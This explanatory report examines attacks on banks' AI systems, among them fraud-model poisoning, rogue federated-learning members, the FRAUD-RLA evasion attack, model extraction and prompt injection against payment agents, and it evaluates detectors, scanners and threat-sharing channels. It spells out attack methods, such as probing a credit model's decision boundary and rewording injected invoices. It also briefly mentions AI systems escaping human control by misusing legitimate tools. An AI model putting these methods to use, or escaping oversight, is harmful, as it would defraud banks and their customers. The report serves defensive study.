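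If fraud models behave the same way, a trigger planted in one type of payment could spread to others once the bank mixes the poisoned batch with its own data. Payment records have much the same format, so a bank's ordinary data might provide the contrast the attack needs. But this may not happen in practice. Clarke and colleagues used small models and made the poisoned data themselves, and the effect disappeared when the poisoned examples had no trigger. A cautious bank could test a new batch both alone and mixed with the data it will actually use.

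The developer of a language model is probably best placed to detect poisoning first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. Tests of the models' answers didn't reveal misalignment until the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, but a pattern in the models' internal activity appeared at 5%. A bank that rents a model over the internet can test its answers but can't inspect its internal activity, so it has to ask the developer about such patterns.

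### One dishonest member in a shared model

Federated learning lets banks train a fraud model together without pooling their data. A central server sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the changes, applies them to the model and starts the next round.

Zeng and colleagues explain that the server may not inspect the data behind a change, so it can't check whether the change is honest. A dishonest member doesn't need poisoned data, because it can make up the numbers it sends.

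Suppose ten banks train a model together, and nine honest ones propose changes to one setting that are evenly spread from +0.6 to +1.4, with an average of +1.0. The tenth bank sends −20, which lowers the average of all ten to −1.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

Robust averaging limits this. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, which gives +0.95 in this example. Another method, Krum, compares the banks' complete sets of changes and picks the one closest to its neighbours.

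The dishonest bank could also send +0.6, which looks normal. The trimmed mean would again be +0.95, so the attacker would do as much harm as with −20. Zeng and colleagues describe attackers who push in the same direction round after round, or imitate the statistical pattern of honest changes. Robust averaging can also discard useful information. A bank that mainly serves farmers may send unusual changes because its customers are unusual, and the shared model would then learn little about them.

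A bank would take a large legal risk by sabotaging its partners, so the attacker seems more likely to be an intruder or a corrupt employee at a member. Either would need control of the system that sends the changes, which is hard to get but is needed only at the member with the weakest security. The operator of the central server could be the first to notice that one member's changes are repeatedly skewed in the same direction. Some federated systems encrypt each member's changes so that the server sees only their sum, which hides this pattern from the operator.

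### Evading a fraud model with trial payments

Evasion needs no access to training data. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that learns to evade card-fraud models by observing which payments they accept. It assumes a thief who has only stolen cards and a general idea of how fraud models work. Earlier attacks assumed that the thief had put malicious software on the victim's device and could read past payments.

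The attack divides the information about a payment into three parts: what the thief can choose, such as the amount; what the thief knows but cannot change, such as the type of card; and what is hidden from the thief, such as what the customer usually buys or what usually happens at a particular shop's terminal. The attack program chooses the values it controls, submits the payment and gets a reward of 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if not. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, to make rewarded choices more likely. Every trial is a real attempt at fraud, so the thief can steal money while the program is still learning.

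Lunghi and colleagues tested two types of fraud model: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple calculations. They combined each model with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments accepted in some of their tests. The real data are payments European cardholders made in September 2013.

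| Data and model | What the thief can't control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Synthetic, random forest | Customer and terminal history (hidden) | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Synthetic, neural network | Nothing | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Synthetic, neural network | Customer and terminal history (hidden) | 80% | 93% | 97% |
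| Real, random forest | Half the features hidden, a quarter fixed | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | Half the features hidden, a quarter fixed | 88% | 94% | 96% |

These are running averages, so they understate how successful the attack becomes. In the top row, the thief succeeded in about 88% of the last 3,000 attempts. But 255 of the first 300 failed, and the fraud system in the experiment can block the card as well as the payment, so a thief would need a large supply of stolen cards to get through the early attempts. Against the neural network with hidden histories, only about 60 of the first 300 attempts failed.

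The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. Both models caught just over 80% of ordinary fraud in the synthetic data, so a standard test would not have shown the difference between them. The random forest with hidden histories resisted the attacks well, accepting 28% of them, compared with 18% of ordinary frauds. It did less well on the real data, where the researchers had to pick the hidden features at random because the dataset doesn't include descriptions of most features.

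Lunghi and colleagues used datasets with equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. A real bank sees far more genuine ones and has to avoid annoying its customers, so it may let more borderline payments through, which could make the attack easier. But the model in the experiment stayed the same for all 4,000 attempts, while a bank can change its rules as soon as it notices a pattern, which could make the attack harder. The feedback in the experiment is realistic, since anyone who uses a stolen card finds out at once whether the payment went through.

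Lunghi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, which imitates genuine payments without learning from its failures. With control of every feature, it got 86% of payments past the random forest on synthetic data. A sample of 1,000 genuine payments worked about as well as the full training set, which suggests even a small data leak could help a thief. Without access to the customer and terminal histories, the attack's success rate fell to 26%.

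Zeng and colleagues describe attacks on other financial models. These include fraud attacks that alter only a few features of a payment, and changes to company accounts that fool a model but still obey accounting rules. The changes to accounts could matter for business lending, because borrowers supply their own accounts. They would also be ordinary accounting fraud, which an auditor might catch without knowing that a model was the target.

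An attack like *FRAUD-RLA* leaves a run of declined payments across many cards, followed by more and more approved ones. If one bank issued all the cards, it could see this pattern first. If the thief uses cards from many banks, each bank sees only a few declines, and the card network or the shop's payment processor can see more of the pattern.

### Copying a model through its answers

The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model depends on the type of model and on how much each answer reveals.

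An attacker can make an exact copy of a logistic regression credit model with 20 inputs in 21 queries, if they can set every input and see the exact probability of default. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into that probability. One query with all inputs at zero reveals the constant, and 20 more, each changing a different input, reveal the weights.

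A real applicant usually sees only "approved" or "declined", so the attacker has to find points on the border between the two, for example by raising the income on an application until the answer changes. By halving the remaining range each time, the attacker can locate one such point to within a thousandth of the original range in about ten applications. Twenty suitable points define the border, so a close approximation takes about 200 applications. A lender would probably notice 200 applications that differ only slightly, and an applicant can't freely change inputs that come from a credit bureau. A broker's employee with access to an automatic quotation tool might find the attack much easier. Random forests and neural networks have far more complicated borders, so there is no similarly simple method for them.

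Researchers measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. For fraud models, this can be as misleading as overall accuracy. The clean model in the relabelling example flagged 2,600 payments out of a million, so a copy that approved every payment would have a fidelity of 99.74% but be useless to a thief. Fidelity on payments near the border between approved and flagged is a much more informative measure.

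The attacker could also train a substitute model on other data. Lunghi and colleagues consider this hard in card fraud because labelled payment data are difficult to get, though old data or another bank's data may work if the patterns are similar enough. Their own attack doesn't need a substitute. Learning directly from declined payments may be easier for a thief with plenty of stolen cards.

Model extraction leaves a trace in the query records. The model's operator, which may be a vendor hosting it for several banks, could see that trace first. An attacker who trains a substitute model on stolen data sends no queries until the fraud begins, so the data theft may be the only warning before then.

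### Planting instructions for a banking agent

Prompt injection needs less access than the other attacks because anyone can send a bank an invoice or a complaint. Zeng and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in such a document could make a financial agent reveal data or change a transaction.

An experiment on such an agent can use a simulated bank with invented accounts. The researchers give the agent an honest task, such as paying this month's invoices, and hide an instruction to send money elsewhere in one of the invoices. The attack succeeds only if the agent makes that transfer. Repeating the instruction in a summary is undesirable, but it doesn't count as success because no money has moved. The researchers also need to measure how often the agent completes its honest task, since an agent that refused every invoice would avoid the attack but be useless to the bank.

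A low success rate in such a test may not be very reassuring. If each malicious invoice has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success. Identical invoices would probably fail for the same reason each time, but the attacker can easily reword them, so a test with one fixed wording is weak evidence of whether an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

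An attacker's gain depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Few of the firms in the UK survey had agents that could complete actions with little human involvement, so an injected instruction to pay someone would often need a person's approval or break a preset rule. A coding assistant may be a better target if it can read passwords or change live software.

The planted text usually stays in the invoice or email, and the log shows what the agent did after reading it. The team that runs the agent could be the first to spot the attack if it records both and can match them. If the team keeps only the agent's final answers, the first sign may be a supplier asking about an unpaid invoice.

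## Which signs can reveal an attack on an AI system

Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange reviewed existing work to find out which signs of an attack on AI a threat intelligence programme could collect. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities", followed up the references in the papers they found, and sorted the results. They didn't test whether any of the signs could be used to catch an attacker.

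Krawczyk and colleagues give concrete examples of indicators only for models that people download from Hugging Face, a public library of models. The examples are four file hashes, the repositories the files came from, and a few network addresses. For the other stages of a model's life, they only suggest what a bank could look for. During training, it could look for unusual patterns in a dataset or altered training scripts. In a finished model, it could look for suspicious weights (the numbers a model has learned) or unexpected updates, and once the model is in use, for unusual outputs. They leave it to future research to define and test these indicators. They conclude that existing sources are a useful foundation but incomplete, with very limited coverage of malicious models.

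The last two rows of the table below are signs that a bank has to look for in its own records or its vendor's.

| Sign | What to record | Where a bank would look | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious model file | The hash, file type and source | Download logs, the bank's store of models | Changes one byte and uploads the file again |
| Repository or account name | Who published the model and under what name | Download logs, lists of software components | Opens another account, perhaps with a name close to a trusted one |
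| Network address | The server that a malicious model contacts | Firewall logs for machines that load models | Rents another server |
| Malicious prompt | The text, its source and what the model did next | Chat logs, documents that agents have read | Rewords it |
| Unusual query pattern | Inputs, decisions, times, accounts and devices | Logs of the model, at the bank or its vendor | Spreads the queries over many accounts and weeks |
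| Change in data origin or label rate | The source of each record, who labelled it and when | Training data, the fraud team's case records | Changes a few labels at a time, or makes real payments that need no false labels |

Network addresses are probably the weakest of these signs. Krawczyk and colleagues list four addresses that the security company NSFOCUS investigated in connection with malicious models. One was last seen in an attack in 2019 and another in 2022. The other two have no recorded attacks and belong to a Sri Lankan academic network and a Korean research institute, which a bank might have good reason not to block.

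### Signs in the bank's own records

A change in label rates is easiest to see within one type of fraud. If refunds to new prepaid cards normally produce 200 confirmed frauds a year, the bank should see about 17 a month. An investigator who relabels all of them as genuine cuts the count to zero, which is easy to notice. Relabelling half cuts it to about eight. If these frauds happen independently and at a steady rate, about 1.5% of months would have eight or fewer by chance. A bank that tracks 100 types of fraud of this size, with an alert at that level for each, would get one or two false alarms a month.

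The rate would almost never stay at half its usual level for six months by chance. But the bank may well have retrained its model by then, and a real fall in fraud would look the same.

The origin of the training data might reveal a fraud ring that poisons the model with real payments. Label rates don't help here because the labels are correct. The bank could measure what share of the genuine gift card payments in its training data comes from accounts less than six months old. If that share jumps from 3% to 12%, the bank should check those accounts before it next retrains the model, though a gift card promotion for new customers could cause the same jump.

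For AI agents, the useful records are those of their actions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, points out that when an AI misuses legitimate tools, a search for known malicious files finds only normal ones. It proposes "indicators of behaviour" instead, such as an authorised action at three in the morning that involves an external server. The same argument applies to an agent that an attacker has hijacked. To use these indicators, a bank would have to record every tool its agents use and know what is normal for each task.

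Many banks may not have such records. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, found minimal monitoring of how models change over time and little testing against attacks. Their evidence comes from a small number of people at banks and consultancies, and concerns AI that banks use for threat intelligence. Security teams probably monitor their own models at least as carefully as the rest of the bank does, so monitoring elsewhere may be no better.

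### Matching files that an attacker has changed

An exact hash finds only identical copies of a file. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from malware analysis called fuzzy hashing, which produces similar results for similar files. One fuzzy hashing tool, ssdeep, hashes a file in segments and gives two files a similarity score from 0 to 100. According to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025), an attacker has to change large parts of a file to lower that score much.

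Krawczyk and colleagues also mention TLSH and LZJD. TLSH slides a five-byte window along the file, counts how often different byte patterns occur, and summarises the counts in a short code. LZJD splits each file into the sort of phrases a compression program would store, then measures how many the two files share. If the files have 900 phrases in common and 1,100 distinct phrases between them, their similarity is 900/1,100, or about 82%.

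Model files are hard to match with these methods because they are so large. A 500-megabyte model with two kilobytes of malicious code is more than 99.999% identical to the clean original, so a fuzzy match with the malicious copy would flag the original as well. The bank could avoid this by hashing only the part of the file that contains instructions, but that wouldn't help with a poisoned model, which needs no malicious code. Further training slightly changes almost every number in a poisoned model, so its fuzzy hash may no longer be similar to the earlier version's.

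Learned binary codes might cope better. A neural network takes features of a model, such as its weights and architecture, and turns them into a string of zeros and ones. It has learned to give similar models similar strings. To compare two models, a computer counts the positions at which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Here is an example with 16-bit codes:

```
Known malicious model:  1011 0010 1110 0101
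New model:              1011 0110 1100 0111
```

The codes differ in the 6th, 11th and 15th positions, so the distance is 3. Whether that is a match depends on the threshold the bank chooses. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, assuming that each bit has a 15% chance of changing when an attacker makes a variant and that unrelated models have random codes.

| Largest distance that is a match | Variants missed, out of 100 | False matches among 10,000 unrelated models |
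|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 44 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 106 |
| 4 | 8 | 384 |

Longer codes are much better. With 64 bits and a threshold of 12, the bank would find roughly 85% of variants, and fewer than one unrelated model in a million would match by chance. Real codes aren't random, though. Legitimate models built from the same base model as the malicious one will have similar codes, so they would probably account for most of the false matches.

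For AI models, all of this is still a proposal, since Krawczyk and colleagues cite no test of fuzzy hashes or learned codes on poisoned models. The evidence is better for ordinary malware. In *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, Prasad and Chawla (2026) compared several methods on large public datasets. They found that no method did well on every measure, and they recommend combining methods.

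### Describing models, datasets and prompts in STIX

STIX can describe a malicious model file because it can describe any file. An indicator for one of the files that Krawczyk and colleagues list would look like this, leaving out the identifiers and dates that STIX also requires:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Malicious PyTorch file from glockr1/ballr7",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-1' =
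     '1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f']"
}
```

Once another bank receives the record, its software can check the files it downloads against this pattern. The analyst can add separate objects for the repository's web address and the server that the file contacts, and link the indicator to a technique in ATLAS.

STIX has no dedicated field for most other facts about a model. The standard, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), defines 18 kinds of observable object, including files, web addresses, emails and user accounts, but none for models, datasets or prompts. The file object has extra fields for formats such as PDFs and Windows programs, but not for models. An analyst who knows which base model the attacker used, or what triggers its backdoor, can record this only in a description or a note.

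A hash is enough to identify a poisoned dataset if the attacker distributes it as a fixed file. It's no use for a bank's own payment records, which change every day and which no other bank has. Other banks need a description of the poisoned records, such as late-night gift card purchases from new phones. In standard STIX, this description would be text for a person to read, which a fraud engine can't apply automatically.

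dogesec, a threat intelligence software company, has proposed a way to describe prompts. It adds an "ai-prompt" object that contains the text, and a separate indicator for what the analyst thinks the attacker intended. An analyst can then change their mind about the intention without altering the record of what the attacker wrote. The indicator also has one of four labels from the security researcher Thomas Roccia: prompt manipulation, abuse of legitimate functions, suspicious patterns, or abnormal outputs.

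The pattern in dogesec's example matches only one exact sentence, so an attacker could avoid it by adding a comma. As dogesec acknowledges, the same words may also be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what data the model can reach. An indicator that works for one bank's agent could therefore produce only false alarms at a bank whose chatbot has no access to accounts.

New objects are also most useful if everyone adopts the same ones. OASIS lets people add objects through "extension definitions", and its committee controls a shared repository for them. In April 2026, a committee member was still planning a discussion about maintaining a repository of common definitions (Mates and Studer, 2026, *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling*). Until the committee agrees on an object for prompts, two banks could easily invent incompatible ones.

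FINSTIX, a profile of STIX for finance, adds objects for a financial firm's infrastructure so that analysts can connect physical and cyber security, such as by linking a break-in at a data centre to a network alert. Its designers didn't intend it to describe attacks on AI models. It also doesn't seem to be widely used. Karaosman and colleagues reviewed 12 studies relevant to AI and threat intelligence in finance. One described a platform that used FINSTIX, and only one of the 12 reported a pilot or live deployment of any kind. A bank that wants to try FINSTIX should check how the profile adds its objects, because OASIS warns that future versions of STIX may not support the older method of customisation.

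### Tests of model-file scanners

The evidence is much stronger for tools that look for malicious code in model files. Many of these files use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands as soon as someone loads the file. A scanner checks the file for dangerous instructions before it is loaded. A restricted loader opens the file but refuses any instruction that isn't on an approved list.

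In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some of which were synthetic. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, a set that partly overlaps with the earlier one. PickleBall and DITTO are also the names of the researchers' own tools.

| Tool | Test | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
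|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |

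The error rates in Qin and colleagues' test cover only the files that each tool could scan. ModelScan couldn't scan about a fifth of the test files. Its figures imply that it missed seven malicious files and failed to scan another nine, so it didn't flag 16 of the 92 malicious files. PickleScan's 0% error rate also makes it look better than it was, because it and the other two older scanners couldn't read seven malicious files with unusual packaging. A cautious bank would treat as unsafe any file that its scanner can't read.

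Most malicious files that scanners miss use a function that isn't on the scanner's list of forbidden functions. ModelTracer looks for only four kinds of system activity, which don't include reading or writing files, so it misses a model that steals a document from the disk. Scanners raise false alarms because harmless models also use some of the forbidden functions. Qin and colleagues found 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" among popular recent models on the site. They inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

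DITTO avoids most of these false alarms by asking a language model to judge how the file uses a suspicious function. Its results therefore depend on which language model it uses. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of the missed files were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model by putting instructions in the file. DITTO still caught the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

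Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe result. This helps only if at least one scanner can interpret the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test with malicious files that the researchers had made. PickleScan classified all of them as "not a pickle", although one was a pickle file.

A bank can avoid much of this by refusing pickle files and using a format such as Safetensors, which stores only a model's numbers. This is getting easier. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories of any age in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026.

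### Tests of backdoor detectors

Safetensors doesn't protect a bank from backdoors, because a backdoor is in the numbers themselves. Researchers have tried several ways of finding one.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner lets a language model write freely and looks for traces of a trigger that the model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a test with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18.

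How well the method works also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Backdoors triggered by a topic or tone may therefore be harder to detect this way than those triggered by a fixed phrase.

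Changes to a model's weights during fine-tuning can also reveal a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every backdoored model in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which the researchers had trained with smaller adjustments at each step. After they corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged all the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. The detector needs other clean models for comparison, which a bank may not have if it bought a single fine-tuned model from a vendor.

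A bank that rents a model can't see its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs only the model's answers, which it repeatedly feeds back as prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. At those average rates, the bank would need about 105 rounds for a 90% chance of finding a trigger, and by then about 16% of clean models would also have produced a false alarm. But the rates varied widely between models. The method found triggers in 7% of rounds on one model, and the only two false alarms came from the same clean model.

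A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates than to find beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. Researchers had planted the backdoors in those tests, and the bank would again need access to the model's internals to use such classifiers.

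The share of models with backdoors is far higher in these tests than a bank is likely to see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one set in which about half the models had a backdoor. The tests also cover only language models. A fraud model made of decision trees doesn't write text or have the same kind of weights, so a bank can't assume that any of these detectors would work on it.

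### Tests of prompt-injection detectors

Detectors for malicious prompts learn from datasets of examples that vary a lot in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues cite ratings by the security company HiddenLayer, which recommends four datasets, advises caution with two and rejects five. One rejected dataset has 602,000 examples but no labels to show which are attacks. Others have unreliable labels or repeat a narrow type of attack.

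A dataset's good rating doesn't mean that a detector trained on other data will work on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets and trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each prompt. Fomin first tested the classifiers on new examples from the datasets used in training, then left out one dataset at a time and tested on that one. Accuracy on Qualifire, which HiddenLayer recommends, fell from 95.8% to 77.8% when it was left out. On Mosscap, which HiddenLayer rejects, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

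The likely reason is that classifiers partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. If all the emails in the training data are harmless and all the role-play is malicious, a classifier can do well by telling emails from role-play. It would then be poor at finding an attack inside an email, which is what a bank needs it to do. Fomin showed that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that seemed to act as shortcuts made almost no difference to the results, so this explanation may be incomplete.

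Widely used detectors also perform poorly on instructions hidden in documents. In Fomin's tests, Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of such attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of the attacks and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's detector caught nearly every attack of any kind, but it flagged 82% of harmless prompts, which would make a customer chatbot unusable.

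The choice of test matters as much as the choice of detector. ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of attacks in the main test in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026). *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that standard datasets cover different parts of the problem. For example, the deepset collection contains attacks typed directly as prompts, while BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents. Results on BIPIA are much more relevant to a bank whose agent reads invoices.

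To study false alarms, Shire and Kim tested seven detectors, including three that they trained themselves. The best of these scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, but it blocked 31% of harmless human-written prompts about topics such as security or system instructions. For all three, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of these prompts. Training on more harmless examples nearly solved the problem for prompts the researchers had written, but not for prompts from public collections.

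Ordinary financial text caused far fewer false alarms. Two of the detectors trained by Shire and Kim flagged only about 1% of harmless finance examples and caught almost every attack. But about 25% of harmless legal examples were flagged, which could matter for a bank that wants to screen contracts or formal complaints.

The finance result may be too optimistic for a customer chatbot. The harmless examples came from a public set of financial questions, and a language model wrote the attacks. Real customers write things like "ignore my last message and send the money on Friday instead", which looks a lot like an attack. Before switching on a detector, a bank could run it on a few thousand old customer messages and count how many it would have blocked.

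## How institutions share indicators and what the law protects

A bank that finds a malicious model file can block it within minutes. Other banks can block it only if the first bank reports it, someone passes the report on, and their own systems can use the report. American banks have had an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for this since the 1990s, when the Clinton administration called for the creation of such centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. Banks can share signs of attacks on AI through the same center, but some signs are much harder to share. The main American law that protects companies when they share has lapsed several times since September 2025.

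### From one bank's alert to another bank's block

Suppose a data scientist at Bank A downloads a language model from a public library and a scanner flags it. An analyst opens the file on an isolated machine and sees it send stored passwords to an unknown server. Bank A now has two indicators to share: the file's hash and the server's address.

Before the bank shares anything, a lawyer may check whether sharing would break a contract, interfere with a police investigation or expose a weakness the bank hasn't fixed. Someone also has to remove details that identify people. Here, that means the data scientist's name in the download log, which other banks don't need. Removing such details would be much harder in a case where a ring poisons a fraud model with its own gift card purchases, because the accounts and their owners are the evidence.

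Bank A then picks a Traffic Light Protocol label to set how far recipients may share the report. RED restricts it to the individuals who receive it. AMBER lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and CLEAR allows anyone to publish it.

An overly restrictive sharing label can make a warning about AI useless. If Bank B rents its fraud model, perhaps only the vendor can act on the warning. But an AMBER label would let Bank B share the warning only with its own staff and clients, so the bank would have to ask for permission before telling the vendor.

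Bank A sends the report to FS-ISAC, whose analysts check it, add anything they know about the server, and publish it as a STIX record on a TAXII server. Bank B's software regularly checks the TAXII server for records added since its last request and turns each one into a rule for the firewall or the download filter. A careful bank first runs a new rule without blocking anything, in case the indicator is wrong.

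If Bank B finds the same file, it can send back a "sighting", a STIX record of where and when an indicator was seen. If the file proves harmless, Bank A can mark its original record as revoked. But if Bank B has copied the hash into a firewall without keeping a link to that record, the firewall will keep blocking the file.

The times below are invented to show where a warning might be delayed.

| Step | Time | How the warning can fail |
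|---|---|---|
| Bank A confirms that the file is malicious | 6 hours | The analyst dismisses it as a false alarm |
| A lawyer approves sharing | 24 hours | The lawyer refuses, or nobody asks |
| Bank A removes personal data and adds a label | 1 hour | It removes the useful part, or the label is too strict |
| FS-ISAC checks and publishes the report | 4 hours | The description is too vague to use |
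| Bank B's software collects the record | Up to 1 hour | Bank B doesn't take the automated feed |
| Bank B tests the rule and switches it on | 12 hours | None of Bank B's systems can apply it |

The transfer between machines takes at most one of these 48 hours, so a faster protocol would hardly help. If Bank A's lawyers approved all hashes of malicious files in advance, the total would fall to 24 hours.

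A bank that receives a warning about a pattern of behaviour, such as new accounts that buy gift cards late at night, could easily need weeks to put it into use, because the bank has to write its own rule and test it on past payments.

### Channels for reporting attacks on AI

FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. Besides the automated feed, members get advisories with short instructions for dealing with current threats. Since 2025, FS-ISAC has also held calls within hours of an incident becoming public. Member committees set a threat level for each region, which stayed at "guarded" throughout 2025 except for a brief rise in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. These levels cover whole regions, so a bank can't use them to tell whether anyone is probing a particular fraud model.

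FS-ISAC gives examples of its intelligence helping members. Two reports on North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers helped one firm identify a person who had applied for 12 of its technical jobs. Another member learned of a data breach at a third party before news sites reported it. FS-ISAC chose these examples itself, and neither involves an attack on a bank's AI. The data breach example does show that FS-ISAC can warn members about trouble at suppliers, which matters because banks get many of their AI systems from outside.

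In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, a scheme specifically for sharing anonymised reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group that receives the anonymised data. The scheme came out of the Secure AI project, which included FS-ISAC and several banks. Reports from many industries could reveal a new technique before it reaches banks, but they are less likely to contain the account details or addresses that a bank could block immediately.

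The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more detailed form. In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA asks for the model's name, version, architecture and source, and the lifecycle stage at which the problem arose. It also asks for malicious prompts, the model's responses to them, and the matching ATLAS techniques. Standard STIX has no fields for most of these details. CISA checks, anonymises and adds to the information before deciding whom to warn. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete forms.

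This channel depends on CISA having enough staff to process the forms it receives. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was sending fewer alerts. He attributed this to cuts in staff and money.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that a draft memo was still circulating among government departments and that there was no timetable. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Nick Andersen of CISA said officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

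Some warnings may come from AI developers, who can see attacks on their models across many customers. SC Media reports that Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials early access to its threat intelligence reports. A bank that uses Anthropic's models would benefit only if those officials, or Anthropic itself, passed warnings on quickly.

### Gold Eagle's scope and its critics

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, on 14 July 2026. President Trump had ordered its creation six weeks earlier in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls it an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a name that suggests it is the obvious place to report an attack on a bank's AI.

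However, its job under the order is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings, and help distribute patches. The "AI" mainly refers to the tools that find the flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. A bank could therefore report a flaw in the software that loads its models, but poisoned training data and backdoored models fall outside this role, and a software patch would not remove them.

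Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and passes selected ones to VINCE, a platform that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University run to notify software makers of flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that VINCE has been in use since 2020, so this part of the process has a track record. The law firm expects banks to be among the first companies the Treasury approaches.

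Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse could turn a flood of AI-generated reports into something useful. But she doubts that VINCE's operators have enough analysts, and warns that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a very attractive target. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks it would be more useful to tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them than to check reports, because companies have become much better at checking reports themselves. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that small organisations without their own specialists could gain the most.

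Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle and would rather rebuild CISA, which already had this role. Others criticise the choice of the Treasury because it lacks long-standing relationships with security researchers. But the Treasury knows the banks, and some large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws.

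A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warns that reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. K&L Gates is unsure whether reporting through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government, which affects whether the law protects the report.

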